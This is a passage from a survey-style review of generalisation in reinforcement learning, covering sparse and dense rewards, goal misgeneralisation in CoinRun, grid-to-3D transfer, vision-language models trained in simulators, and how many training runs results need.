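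A sparse reward can leave an agent with nothing learned that could transfer. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained DQN agents in Minigrid's DoorKey and tested them on unseen seeds. Over three training runs with each reward, the agents averaged 11.67% success with a dense reward and zero with a sparse one. Zhang and colleagues mainly studied programs that OpenAI's coding agent Codex wrote after reading the environment's source code, and these succeeded in every test episode under either reward. Codex could work out from the code that the door needs a key, while the DQN agents had to discover this through rewards.

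### Starting sparse and switching to dense

*From Sparse to Dense* compares four reward schedules in its card-and-skull rooms: sparse throughout, dense throughout, sparse then dense, and dense then sparse. The agents trained with A3C, an algorithm that collects experience from several copies of the environment at once. They trained on three wall textures and were tested on three others. The reward was 10 points for the right object and −1 for the wrong one.

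Over at least five training runs per schedule, the agents that switched from sparse to dense rewards did best with both familiar and unfamiliar textures. Their lead with familiar textures could explain their lead with unfamiliar ones. The results appear only as learning curves, so it is hard to tell whether the switch also made the agents less sensitive to new textures.

The dense reward in these rooms was less dense than its name suggests. The appendix describes it as an extra 5 points for coming within 100 units of the target, in a room 700 units wide. That zone covers at most about 6% of the floor, and outside it the agent got no more guidance than with the sparse reward.

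Two first-person mazes built in Minecraft provide exact scores. In the cross maze, the agent walks to one of three goals, two of which it has trained on. In the playroom maze, the goal moves around within a cluttered area. The switch came after 10%, 20% or 30% of training, and the table gives the best of these three timings:

| Maze | Sparse throughout | Dense throughout | Sparse then dense | Dense then sparse |
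|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross maze, goal 0 | 64.9 | 67.3 | 81.9 | 64.0 |
| Cross maze, goal 1 | 57.8 | 69.5 | 77.2 | 57.3 |
| Cross maze, goal 2 | 57.3 | 57.5 | 63.6 | 57.3 |
| Playroom | 17.5 | 18.9 | 25.8 | 17.6 |

Picking the best of three timings favours the schedules that switch. Averaged over all three, the sparse-to-dense agents still score four to five points higher than the dense ones on goal 1, on goal 2 and in the playroom, but in some of these tests that lead is no larger than the variation between runs. The scores also do not distinguish the goals an agent had trained on from the one it had not, so they are weaker evidence of transfer than the test with new textures.

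The order of the rewards mattered, since agents that started with the dense reward and then lost it did about as well as agents that never had it. The timing of the switch mattered too. In another ViZDoom task, where the agent had to find one of four objects, switching after one, two or three million updates gave success rates of 57%, 78% and 0% on one version of the room. Agents with the dense reward throughout also scored 0%, so testing only the latest switch would have made the method seem ineffective.

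### Do flatter solutions explain the lead?

*From Sparse to Dense* attributes the better generalisation to flatter solutions. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a number called the loss. If small changes to the weights barely alter the loss, the solution is flat, and earlier research on neural networks has linked flat solutions to better performance on new data. The paper measures the opposite property, sharpness:

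$$\text{sharpness} = \max_{\lVert \epsilon \rVert \le \rho} L(\theta + \epsilon) - L(\theta)$$

Here θ stands for the trained weights, L is the policy's loss, and ε is a change to the weights of size at most ρ, which was 0.02. Sharpness is the largest increase in loss that such a change can cause.

The measurements come from three tasks in which the agent receives numbers instead of images. Two of them are LunarLander, where it lands a spacecraft, and UR5, where it moves a robot arm to a target:

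| Schedule | LunarLander score | LunarLander sharpness | UR5 score | UR5 sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse throughout | 142.5 | 8.97 | 0.0 | 0.09 |
| Dense throughout | 139.7 | 8.71 | 64.2 | 0.67 |
| Sparse then dense, early switch | 138.7 | 27.06 | 65.5 | 0.67 |
| Sparse then dense, middle switch | 63.4 | 1,231.93 | 65.7 | 0.62 |
| Sparse then dense, late switch | 168.9 | 7.46 | 94.2 | 0.61 |

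The late switch fits the explanation because it scored best on both tasks and produced flatter solutions than the dense reward. But the middle switch produced by far the sharpest solutions in LunarLander, and the flattest solutions in UR5 came from agents that never reached the target. The paper suggests that these agents received too little reward to learn from. If so, a solution can also be flat because the agent learned almost nothing.

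Sharpness also depends on the size of the rewards. For SAC, the algorithm in these tests, multiplying both the rewards and the bonus for random actions by ten would not change which policies are best, but it would make the loss ten times as steep. Comparing sharpness between agents that finished training on different rewards is therefore unreliable. Comparing the dense and sparse-to-dense agents is fairer because they finished on the same reward, but in LunarLander the sharpness was 8.71 ± 4.43 for the dense agents and 7.46 ± 3.37 for the sparse-to-dense agents, too close to tell apart.

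Nobody measured sharpness in the ViZDoom rooms or the mazes, so there is no evidence linking it to performance with new textures or goals. The paper's evidence about exploration seems more promising. In the playroom, agents with a sparse reward took more varied paths, while those with a dense reward headed more directly for the goal. In the four-object task, agents also did better when the algorithm encouraged more random actions during the sparse phase.

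### A robot that already knew its tasks

In *SA-VLA*, Pan, Wan and colleagues (2026) compared sparse and dense rewards for a robot that had already learned its tasks from demonstrations. They added features describing the scene's 3D layout to π0.5, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. They then fine-tuned the model with PPO in LIBERO-PLUS, a set of simulated household tasks in which the camera angle or the starting arrangement changes.

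The sparse reward depended only on whether the robot completed the task. The dense one also rewarded progress through three phases: reaching for the object, moving it to its destination, and withdrawing the gripper. In the first phase, for example, the robot earned

$$r_t = \lambda\,(d_{t-1} - d_t)$$

where d is the distance between gripper and object as a fraction of the initial distance, and λ sets the size of the reward. If λ is 0.3, covering a tenth of the initial distance earns 0.03, and moving back by the same amount costs 0.03. This resembles potential-based shaping but has no discount factor, and the distance it measures changes from phase to phase, so the guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged does not strictly apply. The simulator also has to supply the positions of the gripper, the object and the destination.

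| Model | Reinforcement learning | Success in altered scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Original π0.5 | none | 81.00% |
| With 3D features | none | 83.25% |
| With 3D features | sparse reward | 77.50% |
| With 3D features | dense reward | 83.00% |
| With 3D features | dense reward and adapted exploration | 83.75% |

The model with 3D features reached 83.25% before any reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning with the sparse reward lowered this by nearly six points, while fine-tuning with the dense reward left it about the same. The dense reward's 5.5-point lead over the sparse one therefore seems to come more from preventing damage than from improving generalisation.

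Pan and colleagues think the sparse reward damages the model because it does not indicate which movements led to success. The resulting updates are noisy and can overwrite what the model had learned about space or tie its actions to visual details that happened to accompany success. The result is based on two seeds per setting. The fine-tuning also used a small sample of the altered scenes, so this is not a zero-shot test.

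*SA-VLA* and *From Sparse to Dense* seem to disagree about whether sparse rewards are useful, probably because their agents started with different abilities. An untrained agent in a maze has no skills to lose, so a period of wandering only takes time and may help it learn about the maze. A robot that already succeeds in four out of five scenes could lose much more from noisy updates. In both papers, agents trained entirely on a dense reward did at least as well in visual tasks as those trained entirely on a sparse one. The papers disagree only about whether a sparse phase is worth having, and *SA-VLA* did not test a switch from sparse to dense.

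### Exploring more than the training levels require

A reward can affect transfer by changing which situations the agent practises. Once an agent has found a good route, it spends most of its training on that route. Extra exploration can help on new levels, even when it seems unnecessary for a high training score.

*Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a cross-shaped grid, where the agent starts at the end of one of the four arms and has to reach the centre. Each of the four training levels has its own starting arm and background colour. If the background is blue whenever the agent starts at the top, "blue means go down" works as well as a rule based on the agent's position. The same is true of the other colours, so a policy that uses only the background colour can succeed in every training level and fail when the colour is new.

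The agent can also walk directly from the end of one arm to the next. If it does, it sees all 16 combinations of four colours and four arms instead of only four. Colour no longer predicts the right direction, so training favours a policy that ignores it. This exploration works like data augmentation, although the experimenters never altered an image.

Their method begins each episode with an exploration phase, which lasts a random number of steps and disregards the reward. The PPO agent then takes over and learns only from the rest of the episode. Over 100 training runs on the cross, ordinary PPO mastered the training levels but often failed with a new background colour. The agents with the exploration phase learned more slowly but did significantly better in the test.

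On Procgen, Weltevrede and colleagues trained agents on 200 levels per game and tested them on 100 others, using five training runs. The exploration phase made no clear difference in 11 of the 16 games, may have helped in three and may have hurt slightly in two. In the three games where it may have helped, other objects move by themselves, so the scene changes even if the agent hardly moves. In the other games, the exploration phase may not have taken the agent anywhere new. It also used up steps that the main agent could have learned from.

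Exploration can also make an agent's estimates of future return less accurate. Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, using a four-room grid and 20 training runs. When they added a few random moves to the experience from which a DQN agent learned, its training score hardly changed and its test score rose slightly, but its estimates became less accurate, probably because some of them relied on poor estimates for moves it had rarely tried. With the exploration phase at the start of each episode, the agent covered more of the grid, kept its estimates accurate and did best on new levels.

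This work builds on Jiang and colleagues (2023). Their paper, *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed that agents should keep exploring throughout training. Their method runs several copies of the agent at once and gives each a different incentive to explore, so some keep trying new things after others have settled on a good route.

The environment can also provide variety. In *Ecological Reinforcement Learning*, Co-Reyes, Sanjeev and colleagues (2020) found this with sparse rewards in worlds that never reset. In a hunting task built on Minigrid, for example, they made the deer move at random more often during training, then tested the agents in 100 worlds without this change, over ten training runs. Agents trained with the more active deer did much better than agents trained in static worlds, who tended to get stuck. They also did better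 than agents whose static training world was regularly reset.

Co-Reyes and colleagues prefer changing the training world to shaping the reward, because shaping can favour the wrong policy and often relies on information hidden from the agent. In the hunting task, for example, training could begin with tame deer that walk towards the agent.

In a ViZDoom experiment in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), Pathak and colleagues used "dense", "sparse" and "very sparse" to describe where the agent started. All three settings used the same task reward, given only for reaching the goal. In the dense setting, the agent could start at any of 17 places around the map, some of them near the goal. It started in a room about 270 steps from the goal in the sparse setting and about 350 steps away in the very sparse one. These starting positions changed how often the agent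 was likely to reach the reward.

Pathak and colleagues also let an agent explore one map with a curiosity bonus as its only reward, given for reaching scenes it could not predict. They then trained it further on a map with new textures and a distant goal. It learned faster than an agent starting from scratch, so some of what it had learned by exploring carried over. Because the agent trained on the second map, this was not a zero-shot test.

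These findings suggest that starting with a sparse reward might help because the agent explores widely at first, and the dense reward then teaches it to reach the goal before it stops searching. Testing this would require counting the situations each agent visited. If dense-reward agents that had explored just as widely did equally well on new levels, the benefit would come from exploration rather than the sparse reward itself.

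### When one reward fits two goals

Exploration helps in the cross-shaped grid because the agent can reach every combination of colour and arm, but it can't help when the informative situations never occur in training. CoinRun, a platform game in Procgen, became the standard example. The agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin, normally at the far right. The reward is sparse because the agent earns it only by touching the coin.

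In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on game levels that always had a coin at the end, then moved the coin. The agents still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level. This is called goal misgeneralisation, because the agent's skills transfer to the new levels but it uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

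The sparse reward correctly described what the experimenters wanted, but the training levels did not distinguish it from another goal. If the coin is always at the end of the level, then for every policy π

$$J_{\text{train}}^{\text{coin}}(\pi) = J_{\text{train}}^{\text{end}}(\pi)$$

where the two sides are the average returns from rewarding the coin and from rewarding the end of the level. No amount of training on these levels can reveal which of the two the experimenter intended. The agent's choice depends on which goal its network learns more easily, and the right-hand end of a level may be easier to learn than a small coin.

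Shaping would not help, because every step towards the coin would also be a step towards the end of the level. The same problem arose with the ball that was the only red object and the only round one. Only levels that place the coin somewhere other than the end can separate the two goals.

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in as few as 2% of training levels made agents much more likely to go for it. Suppose that an agent which always runs to the end touches a misplaced coin by accident half the time and never fails otherwise. It succeeds in the other 98% of levels and in half of the 2%, so its training success is 99%. Training would still favour going for the coin, because that would recover the missing 1%, but an experimenter who looked only at the average would probably take the shortfall for ordinary error.

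In CoinRun the rule for earning reward is the same in training and testing, so an agent could in principle have learned a policy that worked in both. In the reversed red-ball task, by contrast, the experimenters moved the reward to another object and the agent had no way of knowing.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied rare levels that separate the two goals. An agent trained to maximise its average return can neglect these levels because they barely affect the average. They therefore considered regret, the difference between the best possible return on a level and the agent's return. An agent that runs past the coin has high regret on any level where the coin is somewhere else, however rare such levels are. They proved that an agent that comes close to minimising its worst-case regret cannot misgeneralise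 in this way. In procedurally generated grid worlds, methods that choose training levels by regret were more robust than choosing levels at random, although they did not always find the best policy. These methods can only use levels that the generator can produce, so they cannot help if it always puts the coin at the end.

### What a shaped return can hide

Shaped rewards can also make it harder to see that an agent has failed. KAGE-Bench, the platform game with one visual change at a time, calculates the reward for each step as

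$$r_t = \alpha_1 \max(0,\; x_{t+1} - x_t^{\max}) - \big(\alpha_2\,[\text{jump}] + \alpha_3 + \alpha_4\,[\text{no progress}]\big)$$

x is the character's horizontal position and x^max is the furthest point it has reached so far. The agent receives a reward for covering new ground and penalties for jumping, for elapsed time and for standing still. The constants α set the size of each part. There is no reward for finishing the course. A character that stops after 480 of the 490 units it needs earns nearly the full reward for progress, but its run counts as a failure.

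The results of Cherepanov and colleagues contain many such near misses:

| Visual change | Distance, training → test | Success, training → test | Return, training → test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters | 431 → 381 | 0.83 → 0.11 | −205 → −652 |
| Background | 463 → 323 | 0.90 → 0.42 | −118 → −936 |
| Platform colour | 452 → 434 | 0.86 → 0.32 | −119 → −280 |

With filters, the average distance fell by only 12%, while success fell by 87%. With a new platform colour, distance fell by 4% and success by 63%. An experimenter who measured only distance would conclude that the agents coped well with both changes.

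The choice of measure also affects which change looks worst. Filters reduced success the most, but new backgrounds reduced return the most because they more often stopped the character early. The fixed policy that always runs and jumps finishes the course much more often than the agents tested with filters, yet ranks far below them by return.

Each figure is based on the best value a run reached during training, so the distance and the success rate may come from different versions of the same agent. Reporting all scores from one saved version, chosen without using the test levels, would avoid this.

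Comparing returns is even less informative when the agents have different rewards. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the programs that Codex wrote for LunarLander without wind averaged 289.6 with the dense reward and 100.0 with the sparse one. The programs almost always landed successfully in both versions, and the score fell mainly because the sparse version had no intermediate rewards.

A comparison of reward densities should therefore use success rate as its main measure and report it for both training and test levels. If speed matters, the experimenter can also calculate every agent's return with the same unshaped reward, whatever reward it trained on. Distance or completed subgoals can help explain the failures. In a task like CoinRun, the test should include levels where the coin is far from the end of the level, and count separately how often the agent reaches each. Otherwise an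 agent that picks up the coin on its way to the end can't be distinguished from one that was heading for the coin.

Experimenters could also separate better learning from better transfer by comparing agents that have reached the same training success. Deitke and colleagues did this in ProcTHOR, training every agent to 80% success before testing it in other buildings. To compare rewards in the same way, experimenters would train sparse-reward and dense-reward agents until both succeeded in 80% of training levels, however long each took, and then test them on new levels. Any difference in success on the new levels would show that the reward had changed what the agents learned as well as how quickly they learned it.

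## Does learning carry over between grid worlds and 3D?

Grid worlds take much less computing time to run than 3D simulators, so researchers would benefit if results from grids carried over to 3D. A network trained on a task in a grid might need less training in a 3D room than a new network would. Alternatively, researchers might use grids to find out which methods generalise best, then use those methods to train new agents in 3D. Either could work without the other. For example, a method might cope well with new layouts in both kinds of world, yet produce networks that are useless outside the kind they were trained in.

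### Copying a network from Minigrid to Miniworld

Minigrid and Miniworld share nearly the same programming interface, which makes it easy to move a network between them. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues built a go-to-object task in both libraries and trained a PPO agent on the Minigrid version. They then copied parts of its network into a new agent and trained that agent on the Miniworld version for 200,000 steps. Because the new agent also trains in Miniworld, the experiment tests whether the copied parts speed up learning, not zero-shot transfer.

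The network has four parts: an image encoder, an instruction encoder, an actor and a critic. The actor uses the features from the two encoders to choose an action, and the critic uses them to estimate the return. PPO uses this estimate to calculate whether an action turned out better than expected. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues copied the weights for six combinations of the instruction encoder, actor and critic. They tested each combination with the copied weights frozen and with them free to change during training. The image encoder was always trained from scratch.

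They compared each agent with one that learned Miniworld from scratch:

$$\text{improvement} = \frac{A_{\text{copied}} - A_{\text{scratch}}}{A_{\text{scratch}}}$$

Here A is the area under the curve of reward against training steps. If agents went straight from no reward to full reward, mastering the task at step 96,000 instead of 100,000 would be a 4% improvement.

| Copied parts | Weights free to change | Weights frozen |
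|---|---|---|
| Critic | +4.0% ± 3.2 | +2.8% ± 2.7 |
| Critic and instruction encoder | +3.2% ± 2.8 | 0.0% ± 4.0 |
| Instruction encoder | +0.1% ± 6.8 | −3.8% ± 8.4 |
| Actor | −8.9% ± 14.4 | −4.7% ± 15.0 |
| Actor and instruction encoder | −20.7% ± 13.9 | −13.2% ± 9.6 |
| All three | −9.5% ± 9.2 | −31.0% ± 16.5 |

The best option gained 4% and the worst lost 31%. The individual figures are uncertain because the standard deviations are large and the paper does not give the number of runs, but the overall pattern is clearer. All six agents with a copied actor did worse than a beginner on average, while none of the other six lost more than 4%.

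### Why the actor transfers worst

Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues don't explain why the actor transfers poorly, but the new image encoder is a likely cause. For example, the actor might have learned to move forward when the Minigrid encoder's twelfth feature was high, because that meant the target was straight ahead. The Miniworld encoder starts with random weights, so its twelfth feature might be high when the agent faces a blank wall, and the copied actor would walk into it. The actor may also have learned behaviour that suits Minigrid's movement but not Miniworld's, since a Minigrid agent moves one tile at a time and can face only four directions.

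The critic has the same problem with unfamiliar features, but it does not choose the actions. If its estimates are poor, learning becomes noisier, but the agent still tries a variety of actions and sees what reward they bring. A copied actor can reduce that variety from the start. Deng, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) call this negative transfer in *Energy-Based Transfer for Reinforcement Learning*, where guidance from an old policy steers exploration towards behaviour that earns little reward.

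Their remedy is to let the old policy suggest actions only in situations that resemble its training. They measure familiarity with the score

$$\phi(s) = T \log \sum_i e^{f_i(s)/T}$$

where f_i(s) is the raw number that the old network gives action i, and T is a constant. Training tends to raise this score in the states the policy visits. However, the method assumes that both tasks share the same state space and the same effects of actions. Camera images from Miniworld would be unfamiliar to a Minigrid policy almost everywhere, so a reliable familiarity test would hardly ever let it help.

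Freezing all three copied parts leaves only the image encoder to adapt. It must learn to encode a 3D room in exactly the form the old actor was trained to use, which may be harder than learning the task from scratch with a new actor. But when the agent copied only the actor, or the actor and the instruction encoder, it lost less on average with frozen weights.

The experiment doesn't test whether visual features learned in a grid are useful in 3D. Testing this would require a Minigrid agent that sees a rendered image of its surroundings, so that its image encoder could also process Miniworld's images.

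### Ten people with and without grid practice

Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues also tested people on a different task, finding a green target in one of four rooms. Five people played ten episodes in Minigrid and then ten in Miniworld, while five others played only the Miniworld episodes. The experimenters randomly assigned number keys to turning left, turning right and moving forward, so everyone had to discover which key did what.

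People who had practised in a grid world averaged a reward of 0.87 in Miniworld, and those who hadn't averaged 0.90. Ten people are too few to show whether practice helps or hurts. A rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of practice runs from a loss of 0.13 to a gain of 0.07.

The difference between the groups probably comes from a few failed episodes. The players' averages and standard deviations are consistent with about three failures in 50 episodes for the group with practice and one in 50 for the other. Without those failures, both groups would average about 0.92, which leaves little room for practice to improve the score. Adults have also spent their lives finding their way around rooms, so we can infer little from the result about an agent that has only seen a grid.

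### The same task in a grid and a 3D room

Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, trained new agents in each world instead of moving one between them. The agents had the same kind of network, including a memory, and followed instructions such as "put the picture frame on the bed". During training, they practised lifting ten objects but putting only three of them on the bed. In the test, they had to put the other seven there, a new combination of a familiar action and familiar objects.

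The grid had 9×9 squares, and the agent saw all of it from above. The 3D room, built with the Unity game engine, showed the scene from where the agent stood. Hill and colleagues then changed the grid's view so that it scrolled with the agent, keeping the agent in the centre. Each condition had five training runs:

| World and view | Test success |
|---|---|
| Grid, fixed view of the whole room | 0.40 ± 0.14 |
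| Grid, scrolling view of 5×5 squares | 0.60 ± 0.14 |
| Grid, scrolling view large enough to show the whole room | 0.64 ± 0.04 |
| 3D room, first-person view | 0.63 ± 0.06 |

Agents in the fixed grid and the 3D room both succeeded in 99% of training episodes, so the gap of 23 percentage points between them is a difference in generalisation. The scrolling grid closed nearly all of that gap with the same simple graphics as the fixed grid, so the realism of the 3D room explains little of it.

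The scrolling views seem to help because the agent always appears in the same place in its own picture. The small scrolling view also hides part of the room, which might have helped by making the agent rely more on memory. This is not the main cause, because the agents did just as well with the larger scrolling view, which hides nothing.

Suppose the bed is two squares to the agent's right. In a fixed view of a 9×9 grid, that arrangement can appear in 63 places, and the network has to learn to make the same move in all of them. In a scrolling view, the bed always appears two squares to the right of the centre, so what the agent learns with three objects is easier to reuse with the other seven. A first-person camera has much the same advantage, because a bed straight ahead is always in the middle of the picture.

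Hill and colleagues also checked whether the fixed view was harder because a carried object covered the agent. When they made the agent visible behind the object, test success was 0.38, no better than before.

Realism may still have some value, because the 3D agents matched the agents in the scrolling grid on a task that was harder to control. The 3D agents chose among 26 actions instead of four and needed about 20 decisions just to find an object, compared with six in the grid.

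Viewpoint also matters in studies that use only Minigrid, because researchers can replace its default view, which follows the agent, with a fixed view of the whole grid. Two studies with identical levels could therefore reach different conclusions about how well a method generalises. A comparison between a grid world and a 3D simulator should at least use a view that follows the agent in both.

### When the 3D advantage shrinks or disappears

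The size of the 3D advantage depended on the task. In another experiment, Hill and colleagues trained agents to find objects by colour and shape, then tested them on new combinations of familiar colours and shapes. Success was 0.91 in a grid and 0.97 in DeepMind Lab. With five runs in each, this difference could easily be due to chance.

Within the 3D room, the variety of objects mattered at least as much as the viewpoint had in the grid. When agents practised putting about 20 objects in place instead of three, they succeeded in over 90% of tests with other objects, although this version also had a tray as a second destination. Variety had a similar effect on instructions such as "find something that is not a box". The room contained two objects, so guessing would succeed half the time:

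| Objects used in "not" instructions during training | Training success | Success with other objects |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 40 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.78 |

With only six objects, the agents did worse than guessing, even though they were in a 3D room and had mastered the training task. A researcher who compared a grid with 100 objects to a 3D room with six could easily conclude that grids produce better generalisation.

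Hill and colleagues also compared an agent in DeepMind Lab with a nearly identical network that saw only the first image of each episode and had to answer "left" or "right". On new combinations of colour and shape, the agent scored 1.00 and the image classifier 0.80. They argue that moving around works like data augmentation, because the agent sees each object from many angles. That is plausible, but part of the gap may come from the classifier's worse view. It had to judge from a distance, while the agent could move closer during the test, and it reached only 0.95 even in training.

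### Do the same models do best in both?

The experiments with the putting task used only one kind of agent, so they cannot show whether the best method in a grid is also the best in 3D. *Gym-V* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to answering this by testing nine vision-language models on six Minigrid tasks and three Miniworld tasks. The models had no training on these tasks and saw only the current image at each step.

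Gemini 3 Pro scored highest in both Minigrid (60.9) and Miniworld (86.1). Five other models scored exactly −16.7 in Minigrid, but their Miniworld scores ranged from 9.5 to 73.5. The Minigrid score includes penalties, and a model would average −16.7 if it lost a full point in one task and earned nothing in the other five. These Minigrid tasks were evidently too hard to separate the five models, so there is no Minigrid ranking to compare with their Miniworld ranking. Comparing methods across the two worlds requires tasks that are neither too hard nor too easy for most of them.

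### Vision-language models trained in simple simulators

A vision-language model avoids some of the difficulties in moving a network from Minigrid to Miniworld. It can already interpret many kinds of image and describe an action in words, so researchers can reuse the whole network on a new task without training any part from scratch. Since 2025, several groups have trained such models by reinforcement learning in simulators that need little compute and then tested them elsewhere.

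Bredis, Dereka and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Vision-Language Model Training with Reinforcement Learning in Synthetic Worlds*, developed a version of PPO called VL-DAC. It updates the policy for each token but estimates the return once per environment step. They used it to train Qwen2-VL-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, in one simulator at a time. The simulators included four Miniworld tasks and ALFWorld, a set of household tasks.

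Their headline result is a 50% relative gain on BALROG, the collection of games for language models. The score rose from 3.94 ± 0.98% to 6.02 ± 1.19%, or about two percentage points, after training in ALFWorld, not Miniworld. The model may have become better at planning, or it may have learned to give answers that a program could read as valid actions, which training also rewarded. Counting invalid answers before and after training would help separate these explanations.

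In Miniworld's OneRoom task, the model learned to succeed 98% of the time. Its scores on other tests of visual and spatial reasoning hardly changed:

| Test | Before training | After ALFWorld | After OneRoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning a route | 30.93% | 32.47% | 31.96% |
| Judging relative direction | 32.01% | 31.61% | 33.05% |
| Reasoning for robots, plain prompt | 38.25% | 39.00% | 39.25% |
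| Reasoning for robots, step-by-step prompt | 39.00% | 39.25% | 38.50% |
| Comparing several images | 41.23% | 42.58% | 41.12% |

Each figure comes from a single run. The route-planning scores correspond to 60, 63 and 62 correct answers out of 194, so the apparent benefit of Miniworld training on that test is two more correct answers.

Text-only experiments also suggest that skill in a grid world does not transfer well to other environments. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models in one of five environments and tested them in all five. Training on BabyAI raised a seven-billion-parameter model's BabyAI score from 67.0 to 88.8 but lowered its average elsewhere by 3.2 points. Nearly all of the losses were in WebShop, an online shopping task, where its score fell from 28.6 to 10.3. A smaller model gained 1.4 points elsewhere.

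Transfer in the other direction worked better. Training the larger model in any of the other four environments raised its BabyAI score by 6 to 13 points. BabyAI was the only one of the five that listed the valid actions at every step, so a model trained there may come to depend on the list, and a model trained elsewhere may benefit from it. Xi and colleagues found that transfer depended on how much the environments differed in observations, actions and required background knowledge.

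Meng and colleagues also found mixed results when they trained a vision-language model on one game and tested it on others. Training on Minesweeper raised the model's score on FrozenLake, a small grid with holes to avoid, from 0.3 to 45.3. Because the starting score was so low, some of that gain could come from learning how to take part in a game at all. Training on FrozenLake raised the FrozenLake score to 97.7 but lowered the score on the number puzzle 2048 from 0.2 to −2.5. Meng and colleagues suggest that the model had learned cautious local moves, which work poorly in a game where every move rearranges the board.

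### Larger gains from Snake and Mario

In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) report the largest gains outside games. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on Snake on a 10×10 board and on a puzzle about rotated 3D objects. Its score on questions about scenes of simple 3D objects rose from 54.9% to 81.7%, and its geometry score rose from 44.8% to 57.1%. Its performance on other mathematics improved by only about three points.

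Xie and colleagues also varied the Snake training to find out what caused the gains. The scores below average the results for 3D scenes, geometry and other mathematics:

| Training on Snake | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 49.1% |
| Images and text | 62.3% |
| Text only | 59.6% |
| Images and text, without reasoning hints in the prompt | 59.5% |
| Images and text, with rewards for randomly chosen moves | 49.4% |
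| Imitating correct answers instead of reinforcement learning | 47.2% |

The model trained without images still achieved about 80% of the full gain, so most of the improvement did not depend on learning to see the board. The reasoning hints, such as calculating the distance to the nearest apple, explain only a small part of the improvement. Random rewards, used as a control, still encouraged the model to format its answers correctly but produced almost no gain, so practice with the format cannot be the main cause.

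The benefit may not be specific to Snake. Three other models trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B on mathematical problems scored between 79% and 83% on the questions about 3D scenes. Many kinds of training may bring out an ability that the original model already had but seldom used. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) offers a related explanation, concluding that much smaller language models trained on games became better at using what was already in the input, not at reasoning beyond it.

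The model trained on Snake and rotations also raised its total score on seven Atari games from 1,253 to 2,251 points. However, the total adds up raw points, so high-scoring games dominate it, and 700 of the 998 extra points came from *Ms. Pac-Man*. The model's score in *Pong* did not change, and its score in *Breakout* fell from 9 to zero.

In *Odysseus*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B on five levels of *Super Mario Land*, with a reward for moving forward. The average distance it travelled from the start of these levels rose from 270 to 1,512 units, out of a possible 2,316. From selected positions in five other levels of the game, which were not used in its reinforcement learning, it travelled 41.5% further than the original model. On 32 levels of another game, *Super Mario Bros.*, it travelled 23.1% further than the original model. Its scores on general tests of image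 understanding and mathematics stayed about the same.

Those five levels were not completely new to the model, so *Super Mario Bros.* is the stricter test. Before reinforcement learning, Shi and colleagues had trained the model on about 5,000 frames from all ten levels, with descriptions and suggested actions from a stronger model. This training did not improve its play by itself, but it made the later reinforcement learning more effective.

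Even there, the model could improve without interpreting the new scenes any better. Mario usually has to run to the right and jump over things, so a model that did both more often would get further in either game. Testing a fixed policy that always presses right and jump, like the one in KAGE-Bench, would show how much of the 23.1% gain requires vision.

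## How many training runs a result needs

The comparisons described so far rest on anything from a single training run to 100 runs per method.

The number of training runs matters because the same code can produce very different agents. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), which describes agents that learn to operate websites, five runs of one training procedure produced agents that made a required click in 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76% of cases. An earlier draft of the paper reported no successes in 14 tries and concluded that this kind of training could not teach the click.

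### Why identical code gives different agents

The run seed, which determines things like the network's initial weights, affects results more in reinforcement learning than in most machine learning, because the agent collects its own training data. An untrained agent that happens to bump into the red ball early becomes slightly more likely to go back to it, and so has more successes to learn from. A less lucky agent may learn almost nothing in the same number of steps.

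*GzDRL* (2026) isolates this effect in a robot simulator. The learning curves of five PPO runs with the same run seed coincided. Those of five runs with different run seeds spread widely, although the environment seed, settings and hardware had not changed.

Fixing the seed does not always make a run repeatable. A graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding, and training can amplify the difference. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, trained two sets of 100 agents on Atari games with the same seeds and found little correlation between the two sets of scores. They add that even perfect repeatability would not show how the algorithm performs with other seeds.

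### Why extra test episodes cannot replace extra runs

An average success rate is uncertain both because training runs differ and because each agent takes a limited test. If the test episodes are independent, the two sources combine roughly as

$$\text{SE}^2 \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{n} + \frac{p(1-p)}{nm}$$

SE is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured average and the true one. There are n training runs with m test episodes each, p is the average success rate, and σ is the standard deviation of the agents' true success rates. More test episodes per training run shrink only the last term.

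As an invented example, suppose that red-ball agents succeed 70% of the time on average, with σ = 0.15:

| Training runs | Test episodes per run | Total test episodes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 0.091 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 0.087 |
| 12 | 25 | 300 | 0.051 |

A hundred times as much testing barely helps, while spreading the original 300 episodes over 12 agents nearly halves the error.

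Error bars from repeated tests of the same agent leave out the differences between training runs. *Focal Reward* (2026), which trains language models by reinforcement learning, averages its main results over several evaluations but does not repeat all the training, because of the cost.

### Three numbers that can follow a ± sign

The standard deviation s describes how much individual runs differ. The standard error describes the uncertainty in their average, and a 95% confidence interval turns it into a range:

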